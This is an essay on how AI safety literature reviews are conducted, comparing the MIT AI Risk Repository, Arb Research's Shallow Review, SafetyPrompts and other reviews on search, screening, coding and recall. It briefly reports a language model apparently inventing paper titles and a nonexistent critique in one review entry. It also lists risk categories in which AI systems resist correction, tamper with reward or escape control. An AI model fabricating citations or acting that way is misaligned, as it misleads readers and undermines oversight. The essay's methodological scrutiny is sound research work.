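The choice of databases also shows that a protocol can include the unreviewed work on which AI safety depends. Ulurmak and Kurban kept grey literature separate from their primary studies, but Slattery and colleagues accepted preprints and reports on the same terms as journal articles. Preprints and reports now make up 41 of the Repository's 74 documents.

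The Repository resembles a scoping review as Munn and colleagues define it, since the team mapped a literature and does not report appraising the quality of the documents. Slattery and colleagues called it a "rapid systematic review" in the 2025 revision of their preprint. The 2026 article drops the word "rapid", although the procedure is the same and includes shortened steps, such as a single reader for most of the full texts.

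### Screening with active learning

Two members of the team screened the titles and abstracts. They first judged the same 23 randomly selected records separately and agreed on 21, or 91 percent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because few of the records in the search were relevant, so the sample mainly tested whether the screeners rejected the same records. Two people who each accepted one record in 20 at random would still agree about 90 percent of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905), because both would reject almost everything.

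Reading 13,171 abstracts twice would have taken a long time, so the screeners used active learning, with a program called ASReview. A model ranks the unread records by how likely they are to be relevant and revises the ranking as people label more of them. Each screener first labelled a random 1 percent of the records, 264 between them, to give the model examples.

The first model represented each record by its words, giving more weight to words that were frequent in that record but rare in the others. It used the labelled examples to estimate how strongly each word indicated relevance, then put the record it rated most likely to be relevant at the top of the queue. After the screener accepted or rejected that record, the model updated its estimates and the next record appeared. The two screeners worked independently in separate copies of the project.

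Relevant records should therefore come up early, and the screeners can stop before the end. The difficulty is deciding when, because some relevant records may remain among those they never see. The team adopted a published procedure with four conditions and intended to continue until it had met all of them:

- the screeners have found and accepted all of the key papers, a few works that the team already knew to be relevant;
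- they have screened at least twice as many records as the estimated number of relevant ones;
- they have screened more than 10 percent of all the records;
- the last 50 records contained nothing relevant.

Together, the conditions are meant to achieve a recall of 95 percent. The last one, a run of 50 irrelevant records, is good evidence that few promising records remain near the top of the list, but it gives little assurance about rare items. If one in 20 of the next records were relevant, the chance of such a run would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. If only one in 1,000 were relevant, the chance would be 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95 percent, so the screeners would almost always stop. The team left 9,343 records unread, which at that rate would include about nine relevant documents.

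The key papers are a partial safeguard against this, and they made a difference in this review. Three of the four that the team had named came up in the ranking, but the model had placed the fourth several thousand records further down, which Slattery and colleagues attribute to a bug. By then the screeners had met the other three conditions.

The screeners switched to a second model, which represented the meaning of sentences instead of counting words and used a neural network to classify them. The missing paper was among its first two records. They continued until they had again seen 50 irrelevant records in a row. As a final check, they used the first type of model to recheck the records they had rejected, and stopped after another 50 with nothing relevant.

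The condition about key papers gave the team its only formal reason to doubt its first model. But it worked only because the team knew the literature well enough to name those papers beforehand, and it gives no direct information about relevant papers that nobody on the team had heard of.

The team then followed references and citations and asked experts for suggestions, which brought the total to 17,288 unique records. The team screened 7,945 of these and assessed 91 documents in full. One person read the full texts, and a second checked a tenth of them, about nine, and agreed every time. Forty-three documents met the criteria, 21 of them from the database search.

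### Sorting the risks

Five members of the team copied the risks from the 43 documents into a spreadsheet, keeping the original wording and recording the page numbers. This gave them 777 entries, many of which overlapped. They organised the entries using a method called best-fit framework synthesis.

Reviewers who use this method choose the published framework that best suits their material and sort the items into its categories. They then look for themes among the items that do not fit and add or change categories, repeating this until the framework covers all the relevant items. The method is faster than building categories from scratch, but the first framework influences the result, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. They tried to limit this influence by coding the exact wording of each risk instead of their own interpretation of it.

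The team needed two frameworks because some documents explained how, when or why a risk arises, while others listed kinds of harm.

To classify causes, the team started with Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which was simple, well defined and often cited. Yampolskiy classified AI systems by whether they become dangerous before or after deployment, and by which of four causes is responsible: someone's intent, a mistake, the environment, or the system itself. This gives eight pathways, which he labelled A to H.

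The team first separated the cause of a risk from the intention behind it. Slattery and colleagues report that three members then coded a sample and still found "cause" too broad, because it seemed to include intention and timing. They replaced it with the actor responsible. After a second round, they reduced every question to three possible answers. Four experts and potential users reviewed the result, and one of them objected that "actor" blurred the difference between an AI system that acts and one that is only a tool, so the team changed the word to "entity". The finished Causal Taxonomy has three questions:

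| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Which entity causes the risk? | Human, AI, other |
| Is the outcome intended? | Intentional, unintentional, other |
| When does the risk occur? | Before deployment, after deployment, other |

To classify harms, the team started with *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. It had six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms. One member of the team sorted 100 entries into these areas. The entries that didn't fit were most often about AI systems that fail or behave unsafely, attacks on the security of AI systems, and competition between developers or a failure to govern them.

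The team added a seventh domain for the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, and it made new subcategories for the other entries that did not fit. After coding another 100 entries, it reworded labels that applied only to language models. It then coded the remaining 577 and split one subcategory in two, separating AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human goals from AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The current Domain Taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains, including a subdomain for risks from interactions between several AI systems.

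The seventh domain is evidence in favor of the method. The starting taxonomy had no suitable place for a central concern of AI safety, an AI system that pursues its own goals against people's wishes. The team had to address this gap because it had committed to finding a category for every relevant entry. An expert might have seen the same gap, but one who missed it would have had no unsorted entries as a reminder. The starting taxonomy still influenced the result, since the other six domains closely follow Weidinger's six areas. A team that began with a taxonomy of catastrophic risks might have drawn the boundaries elsewhere.

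### One risk from source to code

Slattery and colleagues illustrate Yampolskiy's taxonomy with the example of a person who uses a language model to generate fake news for political gain. This risk belongs to Path B, which covers dangers that someone causes on purpose after deployment. A team member who found it in a document would copy its name and description into the spreadsheet, along with the author, year and page number.

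In the Causal Taxonomy, the entity is human because a person decides to produce the fake news. The outcome is intentional because that person wants to deceive voters. The timing is after deployment because the model is already in use.

The domain is less obvious because fake news could belong under either misinformation or malicious actors and misuse, and the coding rules allow only the more relevant of the two. The first subdomain of misinformation covers AI systems that inadvertently spread false information. Subdomain 4.1, within malicious actors and misuse, covers the use of AI to manipulate politics and public opinion on a large scale. The entry goes into 4.1 because the person acts intentionally.

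Now suppose the document had said only that language models generate political fake news. The coders record risks as the authors present them and do not guess at intentions, so they would code the entity as AI and the intention as "other", and the domain might well be misinformation. The code would change with the wording even though the danger is the same. Slattery and colleagues note that this happens when authors hold developers responsible for biased systems but write that "the model generates" the bias, which leads the coders to attribute the risk to AI. The Repository's percentages therefore partly reflect how authors word risks, however carefully the coders follow their rules.

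### What the team changed and what it disclosed

After registering their protocol, Slattery and colleagues added two exclusion criteria, which they say were meant to keep only the most relevant documents. The criteria removed documents about a single category of risk and documents about the sources of risk or the process of assessing it. Their flow diagram lists a focus on a single category and a focus on assessment among the reasons for rejecting documents at full text, so the additions affected the result.

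Late changes to the criteria are a known danger in reviews of treatments, because a team that has seen the results can choose a criterion that removes the unwelcome ones. The danger is smaller here because the Repository does not assess whether any intervention works. The new criteria could still change which risks appear most often, since a document with 50 entries on one subject would have made that subject appear much more often.

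The coding table that Slattery and colleagues published also lets readers question how the team applied the first of these criteria, which rules out documents on a single category of risk. Two documents that the team added later, one by Coghlan and one by Hammond and colleagues on interactions between AI systems, each appear in only one of the 24 subdomains, so a reader might expect the rule to exclude both. The team may have a good explanation, for example that each document divides its subject into several distinct risks. Readers know which entries to inspect.

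The other important weakness is in the coding. One person extracted each risk and one person coded it, although they discussed difficult cases with the team. Slattery and colleagues concede that having two people do each step independently would have reduced the risk of bias and error. They also have not tested whether people outside the team would sort risks into the same categories.

All of this involves judgment, which Greenhalgh and colleagues rightly said a fixed procedure could not eliminate. Disclosure does not eliminate it either, but it lets others correct some of the judgments, though how far they can do so depends on the judgment.

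Disclosure largely answers doubts about the coding. The database is public and gives the wording of each risk and the page it came from, so a sceptic can recode a random sample without the team's help. If the sceptic recoded 100 entries and disagreed with ten, the error rate would be about 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 16 percent. That would be precise enough to decide whether the coding suited a particular purpose. Readers don't have to trust the coders' expertise, though this benefit is theoretical until someone does the recoding.

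A registered protocol only partly addresses the problem of criteria added late. Because the protocol is dated, readers can confirm which criteria came later without relying on the team's memory. A narrative review usually has no earlier document that readers could use to check for such changes. But to measure the effect of a late criterion, readers would also have to know which documents the team rejected because of it, and then code them.

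Disclosure helps least with the choice of question. The Repository's team chose to collect risks from existing classifications. It did not record how likely or severe each risk is, and it warns readers not to treat a risk's inclusion as an endorsement. A policymaker who wants to know which risks deserve money first cannot learn this from the Repository, and a better protocol for the same question would not help. The telehealth reviews that Greenhalgh criticised had the same problem.

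A systematic review is also limited by its sources. Most of the 65 documents in the 2025 count were narrative reviews or gave no clear method, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed risks that these documents left out. A systematic search provides more than any one expert by gathering many experts' judgments and showing where they differ, but it cannot find a risk that none of them wrote down.

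The Repository is still a strong argument for protocols, because readers can see most of its faults in its published account, including the missing search term, the paper that the first model ranked too low, the late criteria and the single coders. The International AI Safety Report may have fewer faults or more, but readers have much less evidence to judge by.

### The current version

The first release of the Repository, in August 2024, had 777 risks from 43 taxonomies. The March 2026 article describes 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The 31 additional documents came from recommendations by experts and the public, not from a repeat of the original search. The team could assign 1,506 of the risks, or 87 percent, to a domain. Most of the others lacked the necessary detail or did not meet the team's definition of a risk.

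This is the same set of documents as in Version 4 of the online database, which the team released in December 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the wider project that now includes the Repository, lists no later version in its index of resources. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports about 200 new risk categories in Version 4, but the totals in the two papers, 1,612 and 1,725, differ by only 113.

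## The case for combining the two

Some reviewers write hybrid reviews, in which they gather sources by a stated procedure, as in a systematic review, and then have experts select and interpret them, as in a narrative review. If the team that reviewed safety training against jailbreaks had done this, it would still have published its search terms and kept its list of 500 records. But experts would have decided which records mattered, without requiring every study to have a comparison model. They could also have added a forum post that exposed faulty grading software and described it next to the paper it corrects.

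A team that combines the two methods decides in advance where to search, which dates to cover and what to record about each item. It then uses expert judgment to decide which items are important, how they fit together and how far to trust them. Readers can compare the selection with the full list, but they can't trace each choice to a rule.

Most arguments for combining narrative expert review with systematic methods appear in the methods sections of reviews that do so, so the people making them are defending their own choices.

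### Unsettled terms and venues

Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyPrompts*, catalogued public datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. They considered keyword search poorly suited to this. Combinations of "language model", "safety" and "dataset" return thousands of results but miss collections of toxic conversations and tests for social bias, whose creators often don't use the word "safety".

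The search for Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey of the field, also returned papers on sequence indexing, where "alignment" has an unrelated technical meaning. The team had to filter these out. Some academics also use "steerability" as a competing term. A person who knows the field can recognise relevant work whichever term it uses, but a search finds only the terms that someone thought to enter.

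A reviewer who relies on judgment alone can miss relevant papers, because nobody reads everything the field produces. A reviewer who first collects everything from a stated list of sources will at least see titles that colleagues would never have mentioned.

The field also lacks agreed categories. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) attributes the field's lack of stable scientific consensus to the rapid pace of technological change. It takes its structure from risk management, an older discipline, and looks for unsolved problems at each stage: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Arb Research instead uses its own categories, which it has changed from year to year. In 2024 it divided the field into "control" and "understanding", and in 2025 into "black-box" work, which studies a model through its behaviour, and "white-box" work, which examines its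 inner mechanisms. It describes the 2025 scheme as specific to that year.

A team following a protocol can also revise its categories, as the AI Risk Repository's team did. But that team had to categorize every relevant entry, whereas a hybrid reviewer can leave out entries that don't fit.

### The Shallow Review of 2025

Arb Research published the third edition of its review in December 2025. It covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, with a few exceptions. A 2026 edition on the same schedule would run to the end of November 2026, so the 2025 edition is still the latest. One author has mentioned that the team may switch to continuous updates.

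Arb Research's review covers technical work meant to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended harmful effects. It leaves out misuse, policy and general tests of ability, among other things. Arb Research calls the review shallow because the reviewers are not specialists in most of what it covers and spent only about two hours on each entry.

The team collected candidates from:

- arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers;
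- all posts on the Alignment Forum, and all LessWrong posts filed under "AI";
- collections of links that four other people maintain;
- a year of unsystematic reading on Twitter, and several conference and workshop pages.

The team first collected links by hand, then wrote software to gather the rest after reaching about 300 (about 500 in an earlier version of Arb Research's post). A language model discarded links that looked irrelevant and assigned the others to provisional categories. The team found "systematic omissions" in this pass, so it set the filter to discard less, then went through all the remaining links by hand and reclassified them. It also asked a model to build the categories from the papers, but the results were not good enough to use.

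People therefore made the final selection, but only from the work the model kept and the work they added themselves. Arb Research did not measure how often models wrongly discard relevant work, but there is separate evidence on that question.

The review is organised by research agenda, a term Arb Research defines loosely. Papers may belong to one agenda because they share methods or aims, or because the same people lead the work. Some agendas have a clear centre, such as Anthropic's research on circuits, the small working parts inside a model, while others have no leader, such as the routine adjustments most AI companies make to models after training.

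An entry on an agenda typically has a short description, an explanation of how the work is supposed to reduce risk, some of the researchers and funders, an estimate of how many people work on it full time, published criticisms, and a list of papers and posts. It also includes a guess about how hard a version of the alignment problem the agenda could handle. The entry on sparse coding, a technique for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret, gives an estimate of 50 to 100 full-time workers and lists 44 outputs and five critiques. In one of the critiques, a Google DeepMind team reported negative results and lowered the priority of its own work on the technique. A count of papers alone would have shown that the agenda is popular, but not that a prominent group has doubts about it.

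The review covers about 70 agendas. If each was one entry, at two hours per entry, the work took about 140 hours. That is around ten minutes for each of the roughly 800 links, enough to skim a paper but not to check its experiments. The review is therefore a guide to who is working on what, but a weak basis for deciding which results to believe.

To make up for their lack of specialist knowledge, the authors asked ten friends in AI safety to read a draft of about 80 pages, then asked 50 technical researchers to skim the parts they knew best. They thank 34 people by name, many of whom also appear in the review as researchers, including Neel Nanda, who works on interpreting models at Google DeepMind. These researchers are well placed to notice if one of their papers is missing, but less likely to object that their agenda gets too much space. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid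 for the review and also funds many of the agendas it covers.

### Two sets of totals

Arb Research reports in one place that it scraped more than 3,000 links and kept about 800, and in another that it scraped more than 2,000 and kept about 700. The *Methodology* page on the review's website repeats both pairs. The public file of candidates contains 3,300 links, which fits the larger total. The smaller figures may come from an earlier stage, but Arb Research does not explain the difference.

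The share kept is about 27 percent for the first pair and 35 percent for the second. The team added many links by hand that the software had not collected, so neither figure is a true acceptance rate. A PRISMA flow diagram has a separate box for each of these quantities, and a team that completed the diagram would probably have noticed the mismatch.

The totals are also a poor measure of the field's growth. The review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Arb Research attributes the increase both to growth in the field, which it estimates at around 20 percent a year, and to a more thorough search by its team. At that rate, growth would explain only about 60 of the 500 additional links in 2025. A systematic reviewer who repeated the same search each year could separate the field's growth from changes in search effort.

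### The invented titles

The review has an entry on AE Studio, a company that does alignment research. After publication, a commenter from the company pointed out that the entry listed three papers under titles that did not exist, such as "Learning Representations of Alignment", although the links led to real AE Studio papers. The entry also cited a critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", but the commenter could find no such article, and its link was an obvious placeholder. The commenter suspected that a language model had made up all four titles, and did not know how many other entries had the same problem.

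Another reader asked how much AI had helped to write the post. The authors replied that they had written the review entirely themselves and pointed to their notes on how they had used language models. According to the notes, they gave models only "one simple task at a time", such as extracting metadata (a paper's title, for example) or final formatting, and "closely watched and reviewed" the results.

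The reply and the error are compatible if the authors wrote the descriptions and a model supplied the titles. A model that extracts metadata could easily put a wrong title beside a correct link. The false critique is harder to explain this way, because there was no page for a model to extract anything from. The authors do not trace the cause of either error in their notes. Whatever the cause, their review of the results failed for every source in that entry, and anyone who had opened the four links would have seen the problem.

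Arb Research corrected the entry. By February 2026, the entry on the review's website, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, listed AE Studio's three real papers and no longer included the false critique, but it had no genuine critique in its place. Arb Research acknowledges that technical criticism is rare in the field and that its coverage of that criticism is probably very incomplete.

One bad entry out of about 70 does not show whether the others are reliable. The commenter knew the right titles because they belonged to the commenter's own company, but most readers would have no reason to doubt a plausible title with a working link. Arb Research could check for other wrong titles with a short program that compares each title in the review with the title on the linked page.

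### A hybrid with firmer criteria

Röttger and colleagues relied on the knowledge of their field as much as Arb Research did, but they wrote down their criteria for including a dataset. It had to consist of text, have appeared before 17 December 2024, and be available for anyone to download from GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites where researchers share code and data. It also had to focus explicitly on some aspect of safety, which they defined broadly to include bias, toxic language, dangerous instructions, moral values and attacks on a model's safeguards. Tests of general ability did not qualify.

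Their search had three stages. In January 2024 they put 44 datasets they already knew of on a public website. They then advertised the site on Twitter and Reddit, and other researchers suggested 51 more. Finally, they checked the publications behind these 95 datasets for references to others, repeated this for each new one they found, and added 49, bringing the total to 144.

These numbers give a rough test of expert memory. The first list contained 31 percent of the final set, but that comparison is unfair because 59 of the 144 datasets came out in 2024, mostly after the authors made the list. The first list can have contained at most 44 of the 85 datasets from earlier years, or about half. The authors knew the field well enough to write the review, but they still needed help to find the rest.

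The later stages also made up for each other's gaps. References point to earlier work, so they rarely reveal a dataset released last month, but its creators can suggest it. If the creators of an older dataset have moved on, they may not suggest it, but later papers cite it.

Two authors reviewed each candidate dataset. They published a list of the datasets they rejected, with the reasons, and used a public codebook to record 23 pieces of information about each one they kept. The counts are therefore clearly defined, and a sceptic can check them in the spreadsheet, including the finding that 113 of the 144 datasets are entirely in English.

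Röttger and colleagues call their work a systematic review, but by the stricter definition it is a hybrid. Another team could apply the same criteria but could not expect an appeal on Twitter to produce the same 51 suggestions. They concede they have probably missed some datasets and promise to add these to the website.

Their task was easier than Arb Research's because a dataset is a definite object with a name, a download page and a date of first publication, and most of the criteria have a yes-or-no answer. Reviewers can check whether a dataset is in English, for example, by opening the file. Some cases are still borderline. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 reused older data in whole or in part, and a stricter reviewer might not count all of these as new.

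A research agenda is only a description of what several papers have in common. Arb Research split some agendas and merged others while writing, so its count of about 70 partly reflects how finely the team chose to divide the field. Two careful teams could read the same papers and count 40 agendas or 100 without either making a mistake. Some papers also belong to more than one agenda. Arb Research lists a paper on MONA, a method for training a model without teaching it to cheat over several steps, under both using AI to solve alignment and "mild optimisation", which is work on systems that settle for a good enough result. Adding up the papers in each agenda would therefore count this one twice.

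### Authority without the checks

The main danger of a hybrid is that readers will trust it as much as a systematic review, although it lacks the features that justify that trust. Arb Research writes that it "processed every arXiv paper on alignment", which sounds exhaustive. For most of those papers, this meant that software collected the link and a language model judged the paper's relevance. A review's label may not help either, since a "structured review" could have a full search protocol or only a well-organised outline.

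The Shallow Review contains lapses that written criteria and a second reader would probably have caught. It excludes misuse, but one entry covers tests of whether models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, and gives detecting misuse as part of the purpose. It also excludes general tests of ability, but the entry on capability tests claims 34 outputs. That list contains two titles twice and includes an announcement of research grants, which is not a research result. These lapses do little harm to a reader who wants to find people working on a subject, but they matter more to someone who uses the counts to decide which subjects are neglected.

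Arb Research can answer that it never claimed more than it delivered. It put "shallow" in the title and warned that the absence of a paper or researcher is not strong evidence against their relevance. It also published its code and all 3,300 candidate links, and it invites corrections. Open data lets other people correct reviewers' choices afterwards. Because the field's vocabulary changes every year, a defender of hybrids might consider this more useful than a protocol, which restrains reviewers before they choose. The two checks can also be combined, as in the Repository, which has a protocol and takes suggestions from experts and the public.

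The AE Studio correction partly supports this answer. An outsider found a serious error and reported it in public, and the authors fixed it. But such corrections come from people who read the forum and have a stake in the entry, so they are likely to restore missing papers by active members of the community and less likely to do the same for researchers in neighbouring fields, such as Dobbe. The people who know most about an entry's subject may also not complain when the entry is too generous to it.

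Open data would be a stronger check if someone used it methodically. If all 800 links in the review came from the 3,300 candidates, about 2,500 candidates were left out. If an independent researcher read a random 100 of those and judged that four belonged in the review, the best estimate would be that the team had wrongly excluded 4 percent, or 100 works, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 40 to 250. This would take a few days, and readers would learn far more about the selection from it than from a general warning that the review is incomplete. It could not detect works that the search never found.

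## Whether a formal search finds the work that matters

A reader can check the works that a review team found and rejected, but not those its search missed. Supporters and critics of formal searches disagree about how much important AI safety research these searches miss. The measure is recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds.

### Recall when the total is unknown

A team cannot calculate a search's recall directly because it doesn't know how many relevant documents exist. It can check whether the search finds a few papers it already knows are relevant, as the AI Risk Repository's team did, but such papers tend to be famous and therefore easy to find.

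A better check is to compare two independent searches. Suppose the team that reviewed safety training against jailbreaks asks an outside researcher to list every eligible study she knows, without showing her the 20 it found. She names ten, and the team had already found eight of them, or 80 percent. If her list is a fair sample of all the eligible studies, the team has found about 80 percent of those too, and about 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25 exist. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If well-known studies are more likely to be on both lists, the overlap will be larger than chance would produce, and the team will overestimate the share it has found.

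Recall also depends on what the team counts as relevant. A team that accepts only journal articles could find every eligible one and still miss most of the research on its subject. So a formal search can fail because it misses documents that meet the criteria, or because the criteria exclude documents readers need.

### How the Repository's team found its documents

For the first release of *The AI Risk Repository*, the database search found only 21 of the 43 documents (49 percent). The team found another 13 (30 percent) by following references and citations, and experts suggested the remaining nine (21 percent).

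The search's recall could be lower or higher than 49 percent. The total of 43 includes only documents that somebody found. If ten more eligible documents existed in April 2024, the share would fall to 21 out of 53, or 40 percent. But the 21 documents are those that remained after screening, and the screeners did not read every record. The search may also have found some of the documents that came from references or experts, if they were among the unread records.

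The team's rules for when to stop screening were meant to catch 95 percent of the relevant records in the search results. If the screeners achieved that, the search had returned about 22 relevant records (21 ÷ 0.95), and nearly all the documents from references and experts were missing from its results. If they caught a smaller share, the search had returned more than 22 relevant records and the screeners had missed more of them. Anyone with the original search results could check whether they include the documents from references and experts.

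Between May 2024 and March 2025, the team received 44 more recommendations and accepted 22, which brought the total to 65. The original search accounts for only 21 of these, or 32 percent, but this comparison is unfair because some of the documents did not exist when the team searched. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, for example, came out nine months later. If half of the 22 had already existed, the search would account for 21 out of 54, or 39 percent.

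Part of the shortfall comes from where people publish. Twelve of the 65 documents are reports, and seven reports by companies and other organisations were missing even from Google Scholar, which covers far more than most academic indexes. Better search terms would probably not have found them in Scopus or on a preprint server.

### Complex subjects and simple ones

Greenhalgh and Peacock (2005), in *Effectiveness and efficiency of search methods in systematic reviews of complex evidence*, found a similar pattern in health policy. They had worked with a team reviewing how new ways of organising services spread through health care, a subject that researchers in 13 traditions had studied, often without reading one another's work. The team scanned more than 6,000 abstracts and book titles, read 1,004 books and papers in full, and cited 495. Greenhalgh and Peacock then traced how the team had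 found each cited work.

The search planned in the team's protocol covered 15 databases and 32 journals searched by hand, and it produced 30 percent of the sources. Following references and citations produced 51 percent, and personal knowledge or contacts produced 24 percent. The shares add up to more than 100 percent, presumably because some sources turned up in more than one way.

The planned search was also slow. A specialist librarian spent about two weeks on the databases and found one useful paper every 40 minutes. Going through the journals took a month and turned up 24 papers, or one every nine hours. Looking up which later papers had cited a few important ones took about a day and turned up one useful paper every 15 minutes. Three of these were systematic reviews that the team found in no other way. Someone in a coffee queue, who did not know about the project, told the team about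 another major review.

Databases do much better when the question is whether a treatment works. Greenhalgh and Peacock cite an earlier study of Cochrane reviews in which one register of trials contained 79 percent of the included studies and Medline, a general medical index, contained 69 percent. Searching 26 further databases added only 2.4 percent more trials. According to *On using grey literature and google scholar in systematic literature reviews* (2020), Google Scholar retrieved 96 percent of the studies in a set of software engineering reviews, and most of those it missed were grey literature. But the reviewers had already found all of these studies, so the 96 percent doesn't account for any they missed.

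A drug trial is easy to search for because its abstract names the drug and the disease, and medical indexers add standard terms. A paper on how hospitals adopt new practices is harder to find because it may come from sociology, marketing or management, which each use their own vocabulary. AI safety is more like the second case, and much of its literature is not in bibliographic indexes.

Greenhalgh and Peacock's audit has limits. It covers only one review, and Greenhalgh is a prominent defender of judgment in reviewing. It also counts the sources that the team chose to cite, and researchers may be more willing to read and cite a paper that a colleague recommends. The audit doesn't show that a team could skip the databases and just follow references, because following references requires papers to start from, and the planned search supplied many of them. Both the audit and the Repository's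 counts indicate that a formal search is a good way to start reviewing a complex subject but is not enough on its own.

### *AI Safety for Everyone*

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, used a systematic review to settle a dispute about what AI safety is. They argue that public discussion has come to present the field mainly as an effort to prevent existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. They worry that this drives away researchers who care about safety for other reasons. Their review therefore examined which risks the research addresses across the life of an AI system, from design to removal from service, and which remedies it proposes.

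They followed Kitchenham's guidelines and searched two indexes of academic publications, Web of Science and Scopus, finishing on 1 November 2023. A paper's title, abstract or keywords had to contain:

- a term for AI or machine learning;
- a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align";
- a word connected with a stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "operat".

The search found 2,666 unique papers. Snowballing from 11 influential papers added 117, including some preprints, which is why Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe their material as "primarily" peer-reviewed. They kept 383 papers after rejecting those that were not mainly about AI, those whose stated motivation did not include a clear need for safe AI, and those too specific to one application to offer broader lessons.

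They then read each paper in full and added their own keywords to the authors', refining the list as they went. From these keywords they sorted the papers by method and by risk, starting from an earlier classification by DeepMind. A paper could address more than one risk, so the counts add up to 475:

| Type of risk | Papers | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | 110 | A model learns badly because some of its training labels are wrong |
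| Lack of monitoring | 72 | Nobody can tell how a model reaches its answers |
| System misspecification | 66 | Designers get a system's requirements or settings wrong |
| Lack of control enforcement | 57 | A system's goals differ from what people prefer |
| Unsafe exploration | 54 | A robot that learns by trial and error does something dangerous |
| Adversarial attacks | 49 | An attacker alters an input to fool a model |
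| Changing conditions | 47 | A model meets situations unlike those in its training |
| Undesirable behaviour | 20 | A system resists correction or tampers with its own reward signal |

More than half the papers developed and tested algorithms (115) or trained agents in simulations (86). Fifteen were purely philosophical, and only seven tested AI in physical settings. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a broad and practical field that continues older work on making technology safe, such as aviation safety and control engineering. They add that they do not mean to play down existential risk.

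### How far the picture follows from the rules

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their rules left out preprint servers, which are often the first outlet for AI safety research, and that snowballing only partly made up for this. They also did not cover LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, and they call for later reviews to include these sources.

Researchers who worry about existential risk do much of their writing in preprints and forums, which the review left out. Twenty of the 383 papers it included, or 5 percent, dealt with undesirable behaviour, the category that includes theoretical arguments about uncontrollable AI. If preprints and forums held another 400 suitable works, 100 of them on that subject, the share would rise to 120 out of 783, or 15 percent. The figures of 400 and 100 are hypothetical, but nothing in the review rules them out.

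The search terms also shaped the result. Statisticians call a method "robust" if it copes with bad data, so a search for the word will bring in many papers on noise and outliers, which were the largest category. The rule about motivation should have removed papers that weren't motivated by safety, but how many it removed depends on how strictly the readers applied it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh accept that their keywords introduced some bias, but argue that its effect is minimal because their sample of 383 papers is so large. A large sample reduces random errors, but it doesn't reduce a consistent bias, such as a reader's tendency to see every improvement in accuracy as a safety measure.

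Arb Research's Shallow Review shows a very different field. Its team included forum posts and preprints, and did not search for "robust". Its entry on sparse coding, a single technique for interpreting models, lists 44 outputs, about 5.5 percent of the review's roughly 800 links. All the papers on mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, make up the same share of *AI Safety for Everyone*. Conversely, a paper about classifying images with mislabelled training data has no obvious place in a review of efforts to stop future AI systems from causing large unintended harms.

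Some of the difference between the two reviews may also come from changes in the field, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh stopped searching in November 2023 and the Shallow Review begins in late November 2024. Someone would have to apply both sets of rules to the same year to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of time.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reasonably required peer review to ensure a standard of quality and rigour. It means that someone outside the authors' circle has at least read each paper. They chose Web of Science and Scopus because these indexes cover many disciplines besides computer science. A search like theirs can therefore find work by control engineers and medical researchers who have never posted on the Alignment Forum. A reader of the Shallow Review would be unlikely to come across this work. Dobbe criticised the International AI Safety Report because experts had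 paid too little attention to engineers of this kind.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh have shown that a large body of published research addresses practical problems in the name of safety, so AI safety is not only about extinction. Including forum posts would not change that finding. But their review cannot show what share of all AI safety research is practical, or that concern about existential risk is a small part of the field, because they excluded the sources where that concern is most common.

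### A strict review of a thin literature

Limiting a review to peer-reviewed work has a greater effect when journals have published little on the subject. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) followed PRISMA and included only peer-reviewed journal articles. It excluded conference papers, arXiv preprints, books, reviews and all grey literature.

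Their search on 26 August 2020 covered Scopus, Web of Science and the database of the Association for Computing Machinery. It returned 136 articles, or 97 without duplicates. Screening by title and abstract excluded 80, and full-text review excluded another six, leaving 11. The bibliographies of eligible articles supplied 18 more candidates, five of which qualified, for a total of 16. Even with such narrow criteria, the database search found only 69 percent of the final set.

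Eight of the 16 articles were philosophical discussions. Five used some form of modelling, two assessed existing legal or risk management standards, and one surveyed public opinion. McLean and colleagues sorted the risks into six categories, including AGI that escapes its owners' control, AGI with unsafe goals, and poor management of AGI. Only three articles specified what the AGI would be used for.

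These rules exclude some of the best-known work on the subject. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* is excluded because it is a book, though McLean and colleagues cite it several times in their introduction. Everitt's review of AGI safety is excluded because it was both a preprint and a review. McLean and colleagues knew they were leaving out a lot, since they mention that the literature on AGI risk includes numerous books, white papers, blogs and conference proceedings.

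They used a strict publication rule because they wanted to know how far all this writing had led to formal scientific studies. The total of 16 is useful for that purpose, and a looser rule would have hidden it. But they also asked a broader question, "What are the risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence?", and readers who want that answer need the books and preprints. A strict publication rule doesn't suit a question about the world when most of the people who have thought about it publish outside journals.

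### Different words for the same idea

McLean and colleagues' search string also omits "intelligence explosion", the hypothesis that an AI able to improve itself would quickly surpass human intelligence, although their introduction explains it. The string contains "technological explosion" instead. It also contains "artificial superintelligence", so an article that wrote only "superintelligence" would have appeared in the results only if it also used another of their search terms. They name the lack of standard terminology as a weakness of AGI research.

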